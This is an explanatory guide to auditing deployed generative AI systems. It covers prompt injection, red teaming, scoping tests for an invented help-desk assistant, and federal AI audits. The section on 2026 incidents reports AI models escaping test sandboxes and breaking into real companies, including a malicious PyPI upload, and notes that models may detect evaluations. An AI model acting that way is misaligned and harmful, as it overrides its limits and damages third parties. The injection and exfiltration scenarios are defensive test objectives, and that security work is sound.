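# First security audits and risk assessments of generative AI systems in operation

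## What a first audit covers

A generative AI system is an application built around a model that produces text, code or images. The system also includes the data the model can draw on, the functions it can call, the interface and the users. A hospital may use one to summarise patient notes, a bank to answer customers, and a software firm to write and run code. The organisation that puts the system into use, called the deployer, often rents the model from another company, called the provider, and builds or buys the rest.

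A first security audit is the deployer's first systematic check of a generative AI system in live use. It aims to establish who could misuse the system, what it could leak or damage, and whether anyone would notice. For some organisations it is the first check of any kind. In the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier; 40% reviewed their tools periodically and 24% did so once. Roughly a third had no process for checking a tool before deployment. These figures are self-reported and do not distinguish cursory processes from thorough ones.

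### One request from start to finish

Suppose a purchasing clerk asks the company's AI assistant which suppliers have announced price rises and tells it to email the list to her manager.

The application puts a system prompt ahead of the clerk's sentence. This prompt contains the deployer's standing instructions about the assistant's role, its tone and what it must refuse. If the system has tools (functions the model can call, such as one that queries a database or sends an email), the system prompt also describes each tool and the format for calling it, according to *Messages and Special Tokens*, a course page from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The application then searches the company's files for passages about supplier prices and adds the best matches to the input, a step called retrieval. Here it might bring in two contracts, an internal memo and two letters from suppliers.

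Next, software joins the separate messages the clerk sees on screen into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text on which a language model operates. It follows a formatting rule called a chat template, which usually adds markers to show where each party's turn begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the technical documentation for this step, stresses that a chat model only continues that sequence. The model does not remember the conversation, so the application sends all of it again at every turn.

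The continuation may be an answer or a tool call, which is a block of text that names a function and its arguments, here an email address and the body of a message. The application, not the model, sends the email. It reads the block, may check it, and runs the function with the rights the deployer has given it. The application then adds the result to the input, and the model runs again. A system in which the model chooses and calls tools over several such steps is an agent. The final output appears on the clerk's screen, though in other systems it may fill part of a web page or become a command that a computer executes without human supervision.

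The path crosses several trust boundaries, which are points where data or commands pass between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust. The supplier's letter crosses one when it enters the input, and the tool call crosses another when the application passes it to the company's email system. Between those two crossings, the distinction between trusted and untrusted text largely disappears because the letter is in the same sequence as the deployer's instructions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many security flaws in language model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. The markers between messages show the model the structure of the chat, and training can make it give the deployer's text more weight, but neither is a barrier that software enforces.

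Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts text into the model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the deployer's. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text as a user. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, email or web page that the system processes for somebody else. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve him for interview. The term dates from 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) demonstrated the indirect form against real products, including Bing's chat assistant. Until then, people had usually assumed that only the user could supply a malicious prompt.

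How an auditor treats prompt injection depends largely on whether it can be fixed. NIST compares it to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a field meant for data, such as a search box. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, agrees that the two are similar but considers the comparison dangerous. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats a value as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard because they only predict the next token, and he thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fully fixed. An auditor who reports it as fixed has therefore misunderstood the problem. It is more useful to report what an attacker could reach after a successful injection and whether the deployer can accept the residual risk, which is the risk left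 after controls are in place.

### Five kinds of review

People use several names, often loosely, for checking a system like the clerk's assistant. The table distinguishes them by the question each type of check addresses and the evidence it produces.

| Kind of review | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | What could go wrong, how likely and how bad is it, and who accepts what remains? | Rated scenarios with reasons, and a named person for each accepted risk |
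| Security audit | Do the system and its controls meet stated criteria? | Records, settings, logs and interviews, with a conclusion on each criterion |
| Penetration test | Can a tester, within agreed limits, break into this system or misuse it? | Steps that another person can repeat, and proof of what the tester reached |
| Red teaming | What harm can an inventive attacker, or an unlucky user, bring about? | Worked examples of failure, including kinds that nobody had listed |
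| Model benchmarking | How well does the model do on a fixed set of test items? | A score that allows comparison with other models |

An organization may have a rule that its AI assistant shows employees only the files they could open themselves. A risk assessor estimates how likely a breach is and how much harm it would do. An auditor looks for the written rule, the setting that implements it and the logs that show it working. A penetration tester logs in as a junior employee and asks for the directors' salaries. The salaries may be exposed even if the paperwork is complete, and the tester's attempt may fail even if nobody maintains the setting.

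NIST's glossary defines a *security audit* as an independent review of a system's records and activities to judge whether its controls are adequate. A deployer does not have to hire an outside firm, since NIST's entry for *audit* also recognises internal audits, but the engineer who wrote the system prompt should not sign off on it.

The two methods most easily confused are red teaming and benchmarking. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team. They point out that benchmarks measure already defined kinds of harm, whereas red teaming can find new ones but takes far more human effort. Benchmarks also leave out the setting in which a model is used. The same model can help a novelist or summarise patient records, and an error in the patient summary does much more damage.

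A pilot in Singapore supports the same conclusion. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. Participants mostly built test sets for the particular use and rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check public applications for harmful content. Twelve of the 17 applications served internal users. Most deployers were interested in risks to accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules for the particular use, and content safety, so the pilot is better evidence about testing for reliability than about testing for resistance to attack.

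In practice the labels overlap. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a software security non-profit, separates simulated attacks on the model from conventional penetration testing, and both from checks that the model still performs as specified. Microsoft's red team does not keep to this division. In one operation it found that a video-processing service ran an outdated software component that could let a crafted file reach internal resources. Testing the model's answers would not have exposed this ordinary software flaw. A deployer who buys "AI red teaming" should therefore check the contract to see which parts of the system the testers will test.

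*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that AI companies have reduced red teaming to hunting for technical flaws in models they have already built. The practice began in military war games as a way to criticise a plan before anyone acted on it. A first audit of a running system is open to the same criticism, because it comes after the main design decisions. The criticism is much weaker if the auditors have the authority to question those decisions. They could then conclude, for instance, that an assistant that reads emails from strangers should not also be able to send emails.

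### What the first months of use reveal

A late first audit has the advantage that the system has already run on real data with real users. The first operational cycle, a working definition rather than a term from a standard, runs from release into production to the end of the first full round of review, correction and retest. It can start before the official launch. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), treats a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation, and on that reading a pilot in one department already counts. The cycle ends with the retest because, until someone has repeated the successful attacks on the corrected system, the deployer doesn't know whether the corrections stop them.

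A team may try out document search on a few hundred files picked for the purpose, but in production the search may cover shared drives on which employees have been granting each other access for years. An employee can then find a badly protected file without knowing where it is. OWASP recommends querying the search index directly with different users' credentials and comparing the results with what each user is allowed to open in the original system. If the search returns a passage that the user isn't allowed to open, the test has failed even if the model's answer leaves it out, because the data has already crossed the trust boundary.

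Users also do things nobody planned for. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI in real settings, proposes field testing alongside red teaming to learn whether the weaknesses that attackers exploit also appear in regular use and whether repeated queries create new ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it probably worse when an ordinary user accidentally triggers harmful output than when somebody extracts the same output on purpose. Participants in the workshops behind the NIST report described employees who had access to authorised AI tools but still used personal accounts for certain queries. The deployer's records don't include those queries, so an auditor has to ask people how they work.

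The provider can also replace or alter the model while the deployer's code stays the same. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure that new features in existing products met policy before going live. A test result therefore applies to the version tested. OWASP advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live system. An auditor who doesn't record these cannot later tell whether a finding still holds.

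Logs are the fourth source, and the only one that shows what the system did when nobody was testing it. This record is more important now that researchers have found that some models can detect an evaluation, and so may behave differently in ordinary use. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and every tool call. Failed calls deserve particular attention because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an attack right. If the deployer kept no logs, that is itself an audit finding. Keeping logs also creates a risk, since they may contain personal data.

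The NIST report is based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult in the months after release, but it does not measure how often each difficulty leads to harm.

### The order of work

OWASP sets out eight steps for testing, from the definition of objectives to the retest after repairs. For a system already in use, a check of the records belongs before the tests and monitoring belongs after them. In condensed form the order is:

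1. Scope: agree on the system, the attackers to imitate and the limits on testing.
2. Records: collect the design, permissions, contracts, earlier assessments and logs, and find out who owns the system.
3. Tests: attack the system under production settings, including through the documents and messages it reads.
4. Rating: judge how likely and how harmful each weakness is.
5. Correction: change the system, or have a named person accept the risk.
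6. Retest: repeat the attacks that worked, and check that normal tasks still do.
7. Monitoring: watch the live system and rerun the saved attacks after every change.

Records come before tests because a tester who does not know which controls exist, or whether they work in normal use, cannot tell a control that failed under attack from one that was never there. People other than the testers usually fix the problems; at Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams develop the fixes. Fixes can introduce new weaknesses, so Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair rather than a single pass. The deployer should depart from the usual order in an emergency. For example, if the second day of testing shows that customers can read each other's files, the deployer should shut off that access at once and rate the finding later.

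## Setting the scope: system map, attackers, access and limits

The auditors and the deployer put the scope in writing before testing starts. In an invented example, a company with 4,000 employees has a staff-help assistant that went live three months ago. Employees ask it about leave, expenses, laptops and pay. The assistant searches internal documents for answers, reads help-desk tickets, opens new tickets through a database tool and sends email from the help desk's address. Contractors, suppliers and job applicants can also write to that address, and every message they send becomes a ticket.

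The auditors list the components and their versions, draw the data flows and trust boundaries, name the assets, name the attackers and what each can read or write to, and then state the harmful results to test for. Auditors who start from a list of well-known attacks can easily spend a week testing the chat box and never look at the ticket mailbox.

### Components, data flows and trust boundaries

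For an agent, OWASP advises testers to list the tools, the data sources, the code that coordinates them and every outside input, including retrieved documents and tool results. For document search, the list should also cover each source of files for the index, the steps that split and index those files, and the rule that decides which passages each user may retrieve. The staff-help assistant has eight components.

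| Component | What it does | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Chat page | Takes questions from signed-in employees and shows answers | Release number; whether it displays links and images |
| Coordinating code | Assembles the model's input and runs tool calls | Code version; system prompt version |
| Model | Produces answers and tool calls | Exact model version; the provider's filters and data terms |
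| Document search | Finds passages in HR policies, IT guides and shared drives | Sources; update schedule; whose permissions it applies |
| Ticket reader | Passes the text of incoming tickets to the model | Mailboxes; attachment types; filters |
| Ticket tool | Opens tickets by writing to the ticket database | The database account and its rights |
| Email tool | Sends messages from the help desk's address | Permitted recipients; whether a person approves |
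| Logs | Store prompts, answers and tool calls | Who can read them; how long the company keeps them |

The team that built the assistant can probably fill in the middle column from memory. The right-hand column takes longer because it requires answers from the database administrator, the mail team and whoever signed the contract with the provider. If nobody knows which rights the ticket tool's database account has, the auditors record that, and it may become their first finding.

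Next they draw an arrow for each movement of data and mark the arrows that cross a trust boundary. *Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024) lists incorrect or undocumented trust boundaries among the problems seen in deployed systems. Harang is a security architect at NVIDIA, and his team had helped to test and secure dozens of applications built on language models. His main rule is to treat the model's output as something an attacker could have written, and to build whatever receives it as if it faced the open internet. The arrow from the model to the ticket tool therefore crosses a trust boundary, even though the company owns the code at both ends.

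When mapping a system, it is easy to overlook the routes by which data leaves it. Harang gives the example of an application that summarises private notes from job interviews. The user gets a good summary, but the logging system also stores large excerpts of the notes, which the people with access to the logs may have no right to read. The staff-help assistant could leak in the same way. If a manager asks about an employee's sickness absence, passages from the file go into the log, where the operations staff can read them.

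The map should also show what the system stores. Harang notes that an attacker can leave text in the conversation history, the document index or any memory that carries over between sessions, and that this text can take effect later. OWASP adds that when someone deletes a document or restricts access to it, the old version may remain in the index or in a temporary store. Each of these stores therefore needs its own box on the map.

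### Assets and attackers

The assets are the things whose leak, loss or alteration would seriously harm the company. For the assistant, they include the salary and sickness records on the shared drives, passwords that employees have pasted into old IT guides, and the ticket database. The help desk's email address is also an asset because employees trust messages from it. An attacker who controls what the assistant sends could use that address to ask 4,000 people for their passwords.

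Harang counts anyone who can get content into the model's input as an attacker. This includes far more people than the users of the chat page, and the auditors need to know what each of them can access.

| Attacker | Can write to | Can read |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider without an account | Tickets, by emailing the help desk | Replies to those tickets |
| Ordinary employee | The chat, tickets and any shared folder open to all staff | The assistant's answers and the files the employee's account can open |
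| Contractor who maintains the IT guides | Pages that employees and the assistant rely on | The guides and the assistant's answers |
| Intruder with a stolen employee account | Everything that employee can write to | The employee's files and saved conversations |
| Member of the operations staff | Log settings | Stored prompts, answers and tool calls |

The table separates writing from reading because the attacker behind an indirect prompt injection only needs to write. A job applicant has no account and cannot open any files. But when an HR officer asks the assistant to summarise the applicant's ticket, any instruction in the applicant's text enters a request that may run with the officer's rights. Harang describes a case in which the attacker only had to share a malicious document with the victim. The victim received no notice of it, and the document became part of what their assistant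 searched.

The auditors also include the honest employee who asks a clumsy question. She isn't an attacker, but the salary file leaks just the same.

### Five test objectives

A test objective names an attacker, a route and a harmful result, in terms that let two people agree on whether the result occurred. "The assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection" does not qualify, because nobody could say what would disprove it. By tracing routes from the attackers' table to the assets, the auditors arrive at five results to test for:

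1. An employee obtains content from a file that the employee's account cannot open, whether in an answer, in the search results or in a log.
2. Text in an outsider's ticket causes the assistant to send internal information to an address outside the company.
3. A document that an ordinary employee can edit causes the assistant to give other employees false instructions, such as a fraudulent address for changing their bank details.
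4. A chat message or ticket causes the ticket tool to read, change or delete existing records, when its only job is to open new ones.
5. Any of these happens without raising an alert, or without leaving enough in the logs for someone to reconstruct it.

The third objective depends on a realistic starting point. OWASP recommends planting test documents through the same access that the attacker would have, such as a wiki edit or an upload to a shared drive. A tester who uses an administrator's account to put a page at the top of the index has shown only what an administrator can do. If the company relies on a person to approve outgoing emails, that person's judgement is also in scope. OWASP suggests testing whether false urgency, confusion or fatigue makes an approver accept a bad request they would normally stop.

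OWASP advises testers to set aside attacks whose success the deployer would accept, but to keep a record of them in case circumstances or the deployer's tolerance for risk change. A company may well not mind if an employee gets the staff-help assistant to write a rude limerick. Harang says that jailbreaking, which means getting a model to disobey its instructions or built-in limits, is hardly a security issue. His view suits an internal tool better than a public one. For instance, OWASP describes a customer who persuades a car dealer's chatbot to quote a price, which the dealer might then have to honour.

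The scope should also record what the auditors will leave untested. OWASP asks testers to set minimum coverage in advance, including which parts they will test and how deeply, and it treats gaps in coverage as findings. If the budget does not cover testing ticket attachments, the auditors have to state this in the final report, because otherwise readers will assume that someone checked them.

### What MITRE ATLAS can add

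The auditors can compare their list with MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. ATLAS groups attack techniques by tactic, which is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as getting in or taking data out. It also includes case studies of real attacks and of demonstrations by researchers.

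ATLAS is most useful for checking whether the auditors have forgotten any attack routes. In its terms, the second objective is an indirect prompt injection followed by exfiltration, the removal of data from the system. The auditors then go through the other tactics. Under persistence, an attacker's ability to stay in a system, they realise that a planted document could sit in the index for weeks before an employee's question retrieves it, so they extend the third objective to cover delayed effects. The catalogue's standard names also let the company compare its findings with another tester's.

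ATLAS does not contain the facts that decide whether an attack would work here, such as whether this email tool accepts outside addresses or which rights this database account holds. An entry shows that somebody has carried out or demonstrated a technique, which is weak evidence of how often it happens and no evidence of how much it would harm this company. The catalogue also deals with adversaries, so it does not cover an employee who finds a salary file by accident, although that may be the most likely way for the assistant to fail the first objective. Testing forty techniques from the catalogue would achieve very little if the tester never tried the email tool.

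### How much the auditors can see

A black-box tester gets only what an attacker would have, here perhaps an employee account and the help desk's address. The findings are hard to dispute because the tester had no inside help. But the tester learns very little from a failed attack. If the assistant doesn't reveal the directors' salaries, the search may have withheld the file, or the model may have received the file and left the salaries out of its answer, and the tester cannot tell which.

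Some of OWASP's tests are impractical without access to the code, the settings and the logs. In one, the tester sends crafted commands directly to the layer that controls the tools, to learn whether any check exists outside the system prompt. In another, the tester tries to reconstruct the original documents from the numerical codes in the search index, as an intruder who had copied the index might. For a first audit, broad access is usually the better use of the money, because the company needs to find its weaknesses more than it needs to know how long a stranger would take to find them. A short black-box test by someone who has not seen the system map is still worth adding, because the map may be wrong.

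Access also determines how far a conclusion can be trusted. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest level the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Their scheme is not meant for a help-desk assistant, but a deployer can still apply the principle by noting beside each conclusion whether the auditor saw the evidence or relied on an employee's statement.

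The choice between testing the live system and a copy depends on the objective. Attacks on the ticket tool could destroy real records, so they belong on a copy. But the first objective is far too easy to pass on a copy that lacks the badly set permissions of the real shared drives. Testers can run the destructive attacks on the copy, then use test accounts on the live system to check, without changing anything, which files the search returns. They also check that the copy's settings match the live system's.

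Internal auditors know the company's history, including which departments don't clean up their folders, but they have to keep working with the people whose mistakes they report. External auditors are less constrained by such relationships, but the company they audit pays them and may control what they publish.

Two arrangements between the AI developer Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, show how widely an auditor's access and publication rights can vary. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state at the outset that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. They add that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR changed no conclusions, only minor points of wording, clarification and method. Under a newer and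 much looser arrangement, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions for matters such as customer data.

Both sets of terms are public, so readers can take them into account when weighing a review. The company with the staff-help assistant should state in its contract who pays, who may edit the report, and whether the board receives the unedited version. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and the industry they audit. They also want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions.

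Illinois SB 315 places its audit duties on large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and not on a firm that rents one for its help desk. California's AB 1405 provides for a state register in which auditors enrol. A deployer should confirm the current status and start date of either measure before citing it in a contract.

### Testing an application built on a provider's model

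Because the company rents its model, it can authorise tests of its own prompts, document index, tools, permissions and chat page, but not attacks on the provider's computers. Even the permitted tests send hostile text through the provider's service, and the provider's terms of use may forbid attempts to get round its safeguards. The auditors should therefore read the contract and the usage policy, and get written permission for anything doubtful. The cloud company that hosts the assistant may have separate rules on penetration testing. Using a separate account for the tests is a sensible precaution, in case the provider suspends access after a burst of suspicious prompts.

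Most of the five objectives can be tested without dangerous content. For example, the tester can show that a ticket can make the assistant send data outside by using a ticket to make it send a harmless code word to an outside mailbox the tester controls.

The provider's own filters can also mislead the testers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's generally released models come with classifiers, programs that check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited activity such as writing malware. If such a filter blocks a test attack, the result doesn't show whether the ticket tool would have obeyed. Less conspicuous wording might get through, and the provider can change the filter at any time. The auditors should note which control stopped each attack and then test the tool directly.

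Only the provider can answer some other questions, such as how it protects the model from theft and what it does with the text it receives. Harang ranks the possible terms on logging, from a contract that rules out storing prompts and responses, which is best, to one that lets the provider do as it likes with them. The company should settle these terms before testing starts, because the test data will go to the provider too.

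### Written limits

Conventional penetration tests already have most of the rules an AI test needs. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on this year's testing accidents, lists the usual ones: named targets and excluded systems, specified credentials, written stop conditions, a requirement that the tester report any contact with production data, and an agreed period for keeping the evidence.

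For the staff-help assistant, testers may attack the copy, use four test accounts and run the read-only checks on the live search. They may not test the payroll system, the provider's servers or employees' real mailboxes. Someone with the authority to permit the tests signs the document, because an unauthorised break-in may be a crime even if well intentioned.

The auditors use synthetic data instead of real records wherever the test allows. They invent a director, give her a salary that appears nowhere else in the company's files, and save the figure in a folder that the test accounts cannot open. If the figure turns up in an answer, an email or a log, they have proof of a leak without exposing a real person's salary. They fill the ticket database on the copy with invented tickets from invented people. For email addresses, they use domain names that internet authorities have reserved for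 testing, because an invented company name may belong to a real business.

The stop conditions should be specific enough that testers don't have to interpret them. The testers stop if they see a real employee's personal data, if a message reaches anyone outside the test, if the live service slows down, or if they find signs of a genuine intruder. They then call a named contact who is on call throughout the test and can switch off the assistant without anyone else's approval. Before the first attack, the testers call the contact and watch them switch the assistant off.

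### When tests reached real companies

All these limits depend on the test environment being as closed as everyone believes. In 2026 several AI companies discovered that their test environments were not. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that, across six of them, its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

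The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The security firm Irregular had supplied the environment. The machines were connected to the internet, although the model had been told in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access.

In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the last run, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one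 company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic found those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, so the break-in went undetected for about seven months. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case of similar or greater severity.

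Google had the same problem with the same testing firm, Irregular. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. It guessed a password at one company, which had the same name as the fictional target, and got into the other two with credentials from public repositories. Google says that the model stopped in each case, and that it did not disclose the breaches publicly because they caused no damage. Even if Google's account is complete, the model stopped only after it had logged in. Irregular told Google about the breaches at the end of July, more than two months after they happened. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that the same issue had affected the other AI companies and that it had since resolved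 every known problem on its side.

### What failed and what changed

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that he told an audience in London the firm had not set up the isolation controls as intended for those tests, and that he has disclosed few technical details. According to Anthropic's fuller account, nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests began, and nobody was watching these runs as they happened. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the hidden text. The false statement that there was no internet access probably made matters worse, because the model then mistook the real systems it met for part of the exercise.

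It is less clear how much the models are to blame. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. A month later, it described both kinds of failure. It now thought the models might have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and that they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Lahav blames the configuration. A deployer can plan its own tests without settling the question, since a properly closed network would have prevented all the known break-ins from Irregular's environment. It might not have prevented OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, where the models got out through an unknown flaw, so isolated tests also need live monitoring.

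Anthropic paused its external cyber tests and resumed them under new rules for testing partners. By default, the environment may connect only to the model's own interface, and testers verify this before every evaluation. They first have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. They also confirm that the exercise is solvable, because a model that cannot reach its intended target tends to look for another. Testers must state in the prompt what is out of bounds, as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim about the environment. A monitor that has been given the scope watches the run and, if the model leaves that scope, alerts a person and ends the exercise. Irregular has also changed its procedures. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports Google's statement that it worked with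 its testing partner on those changes.

Some people do not want test environments closed by default. Bloomberg reports that Lahav and the UK's AI Security Institute, among others, think the best way to measure some models' hacking abilities may be to give them controlled access to realistic online environments. The risk is considerable. In August the institute reported that a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet after being deliberately given access to it. The argument for online access is also weak for a staff-help assistant, because its auditors are not trying to measure its hacking ability.

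Those auditors are working with an ordinary released model and its safeguards, so an attack on 9,000 targets is unlikely. The same set-up mistake could still do damage on a smaller scale. For example, if an engineer clones the assistant for testing but forgets to disconnect the clone from the company's real mail server, the first successful attack on the email tool sends a message to a real supplier.

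Checking that the copy is isolated takes an afternoon. A tester inside the copy tries to reach an outside website, the real mail server, the live ticket database and the shared drives, and confirms in the network logs that every attempt failed. The outside mailbox needed for the second objective can be on a dummy mail server within the test network. The tester repeats the check after any configuration change and keeps the results with the evidence.

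A defect may still come to light months later, perhaps during a test for another customer. SC Media's commentary recommends contract terms to cover this. The testing firm would keep a dated record of each run, with the version of the environment, the network rules in force, the list of targets and the model's configuration. If it later found a serious fault in an environment used for the customer's tests, it would have to notify the customer, no matter whose test revealed the fault. The customer could also ask which of its past runs were affected. SC Media presents these terms as proposals, not established practice, and a small deployer may struggle to get them from a large testing firm. The run record is the most important term, because without it the firm may be unable to tell which runs were affected.

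## Checking ownership, risk classification and records

Before the testers attack the staff-help assistant, the auditors read documents, interview the people responsible and search the logs. They can find serious problems at this stage. For example, if no manager is accountable for the assistant, nobody has the authority to accept its residual risk or pay for repairs.

The table lists seven questions, the evidence that settles each one, and a weaker answer the auditors may get instead. Where possible, the auditors rely on records from another department or the system itself, because the assistant's own team may answer honestly and still be wrong.

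| Question | Evidence that settles it | Weaker answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system in the inventory? | An entry that matches the versions, data sources and tools on the system map | "It should be in there" |
| Who owns it? | A named person who confirms the role and can have the system switched off | The name of a department |
| How did the company classify its risk? | A dated decision with reasons, compared with a sample of real use | A label without reasons |
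| Did someone authorise it? | A signed approval from before launch that covers the present version and states the accepted risks | An approval of the pilot |
| Can anyone trace its output? | A sample of sent emails, each traced to its prompt, user and model version | A rule that staff must label AI text |
| Where do users report errors? | A trial report, followed to the person who acts on it | A general help-desk address |
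| Which unapproved tools do staff use? | Network logs, expense claims and confidential interviews | The list of approved tools |

### Criteria to audit against

The auditors first measure the answers against the company's own policies, but a company that launched its first assistant three months ago may not have written any.

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, sets requirements for how US federal agencies use AI. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), an inspection of the Department of Agriculture by its inspector general, lists the main deadlines. Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. They had until 29 December 2025 to write a policy on generative AI, and until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum risk management practices to high-impact AI. AI is high-impact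 if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect, for instance, people's health or their access to public services. The minimum practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, training and human oversight. M-25-21 doesn't bind private companies, but its requirements are specific enough that they could adopt them.

NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), published in July 2024, is a voluntary supplement to the institute's general framework for managing AI risk. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, such as confidently stated falsehoods and leaks of personal data, and suggests actions against them. The profile is useful for deciding what to ask, but many of its suggestions are too general to be marked pass or fail, so auditors have to turn them into specific checks.

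ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI. Outside bodies can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. A certificate is evidence that the organisation has a procedure for assigning owners and assessing risks, but the auditors still have to check whether anyone applied that procedure to this assistant.

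NIST is still preparing more specific security criteria. Its SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, and an overlay adapts those controls to one type of system. In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper for a series of AI overlays, including one for organisations that adapt and use generative AI assistants. It renamed the project on 20 October 2026. The updated project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still lists the generative overlay only as a proposed use case, without a draft. The only available outline, from January 2026, is for predictive AI. If a supplier claims that its assistant complies with NIST's generative AI overlay, the auditors should ask which document it means. Until a draft appears, they can use the ordinary SP 800-53 controls on access, logging and system changes.

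The new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". According to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, the new terms cover the same systems for now, and agencies don't have to alter earlier documents. Anyone searching federal contracts or policies by keyword now needs both sets of terms.

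### What four federal audits examined

Public examples of this kind of check come mostly from government. Two concern the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) published *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General (OIG) published *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) in June. None of these three checks, nor the Department of Agriculture (USDA) inspection, was a penetration test.

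| Audit | What the auditors examined | What concerns generative AI in particular |
|---|---|---|
| TIGTA, November 2024 | The IRS's AI inventory, governance and web traffic logs | Staff access to outside generative AI websites |
| GAO, March 2026 | The IRS's AI inventory, workforce and investments | Very little |
| USDA OIG, May 2026 | Policies, inventory and authorisations for all operational AI | The missing generative AI policy |
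| VA OIG, June 2026 | Two chat tools in clinical work | Everything |

The third column matters because an AI inventory mixes very different technologies. One of the IRS's oldest entries uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to predict how many criminal investigators will leave. A chatbot may not be generative either. TIGTA describes an IRS payments chatbot that uses AI only to match the taxpayer's question to a prewritten reply. A count of AI systems with poor paperwork can therefore include systems that are not generative.

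### Inventories that leave systems out

USDA builds its AI inventory by asking project owners once a year what they are running. USDA OIG could not verify that the resulting list of 82 operational uses was complete or accurate. The department still met OMB's inventory requirement, which is to publish an inventory every year. An audit that checked only whether an inventory existed would not have tested whether it was complete or accurate.

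The IRS listed 10 AI projects in August 2022, 9 in June 2023 and 33 in July 2023, though many of the 33 turned out not to use AI. By February 2024 it listed 68, and GAO counted 126 active uses in June 2025. Much of the growth came from new uses, since the IRS had begun 84 of the 126 in the previous three years. But another 43 had begun before August 2022 and were added to the internal inventory only in 2023 or later. A tool that looks for possible insider threats was missing from the inventory between November 2022 and June 2025.

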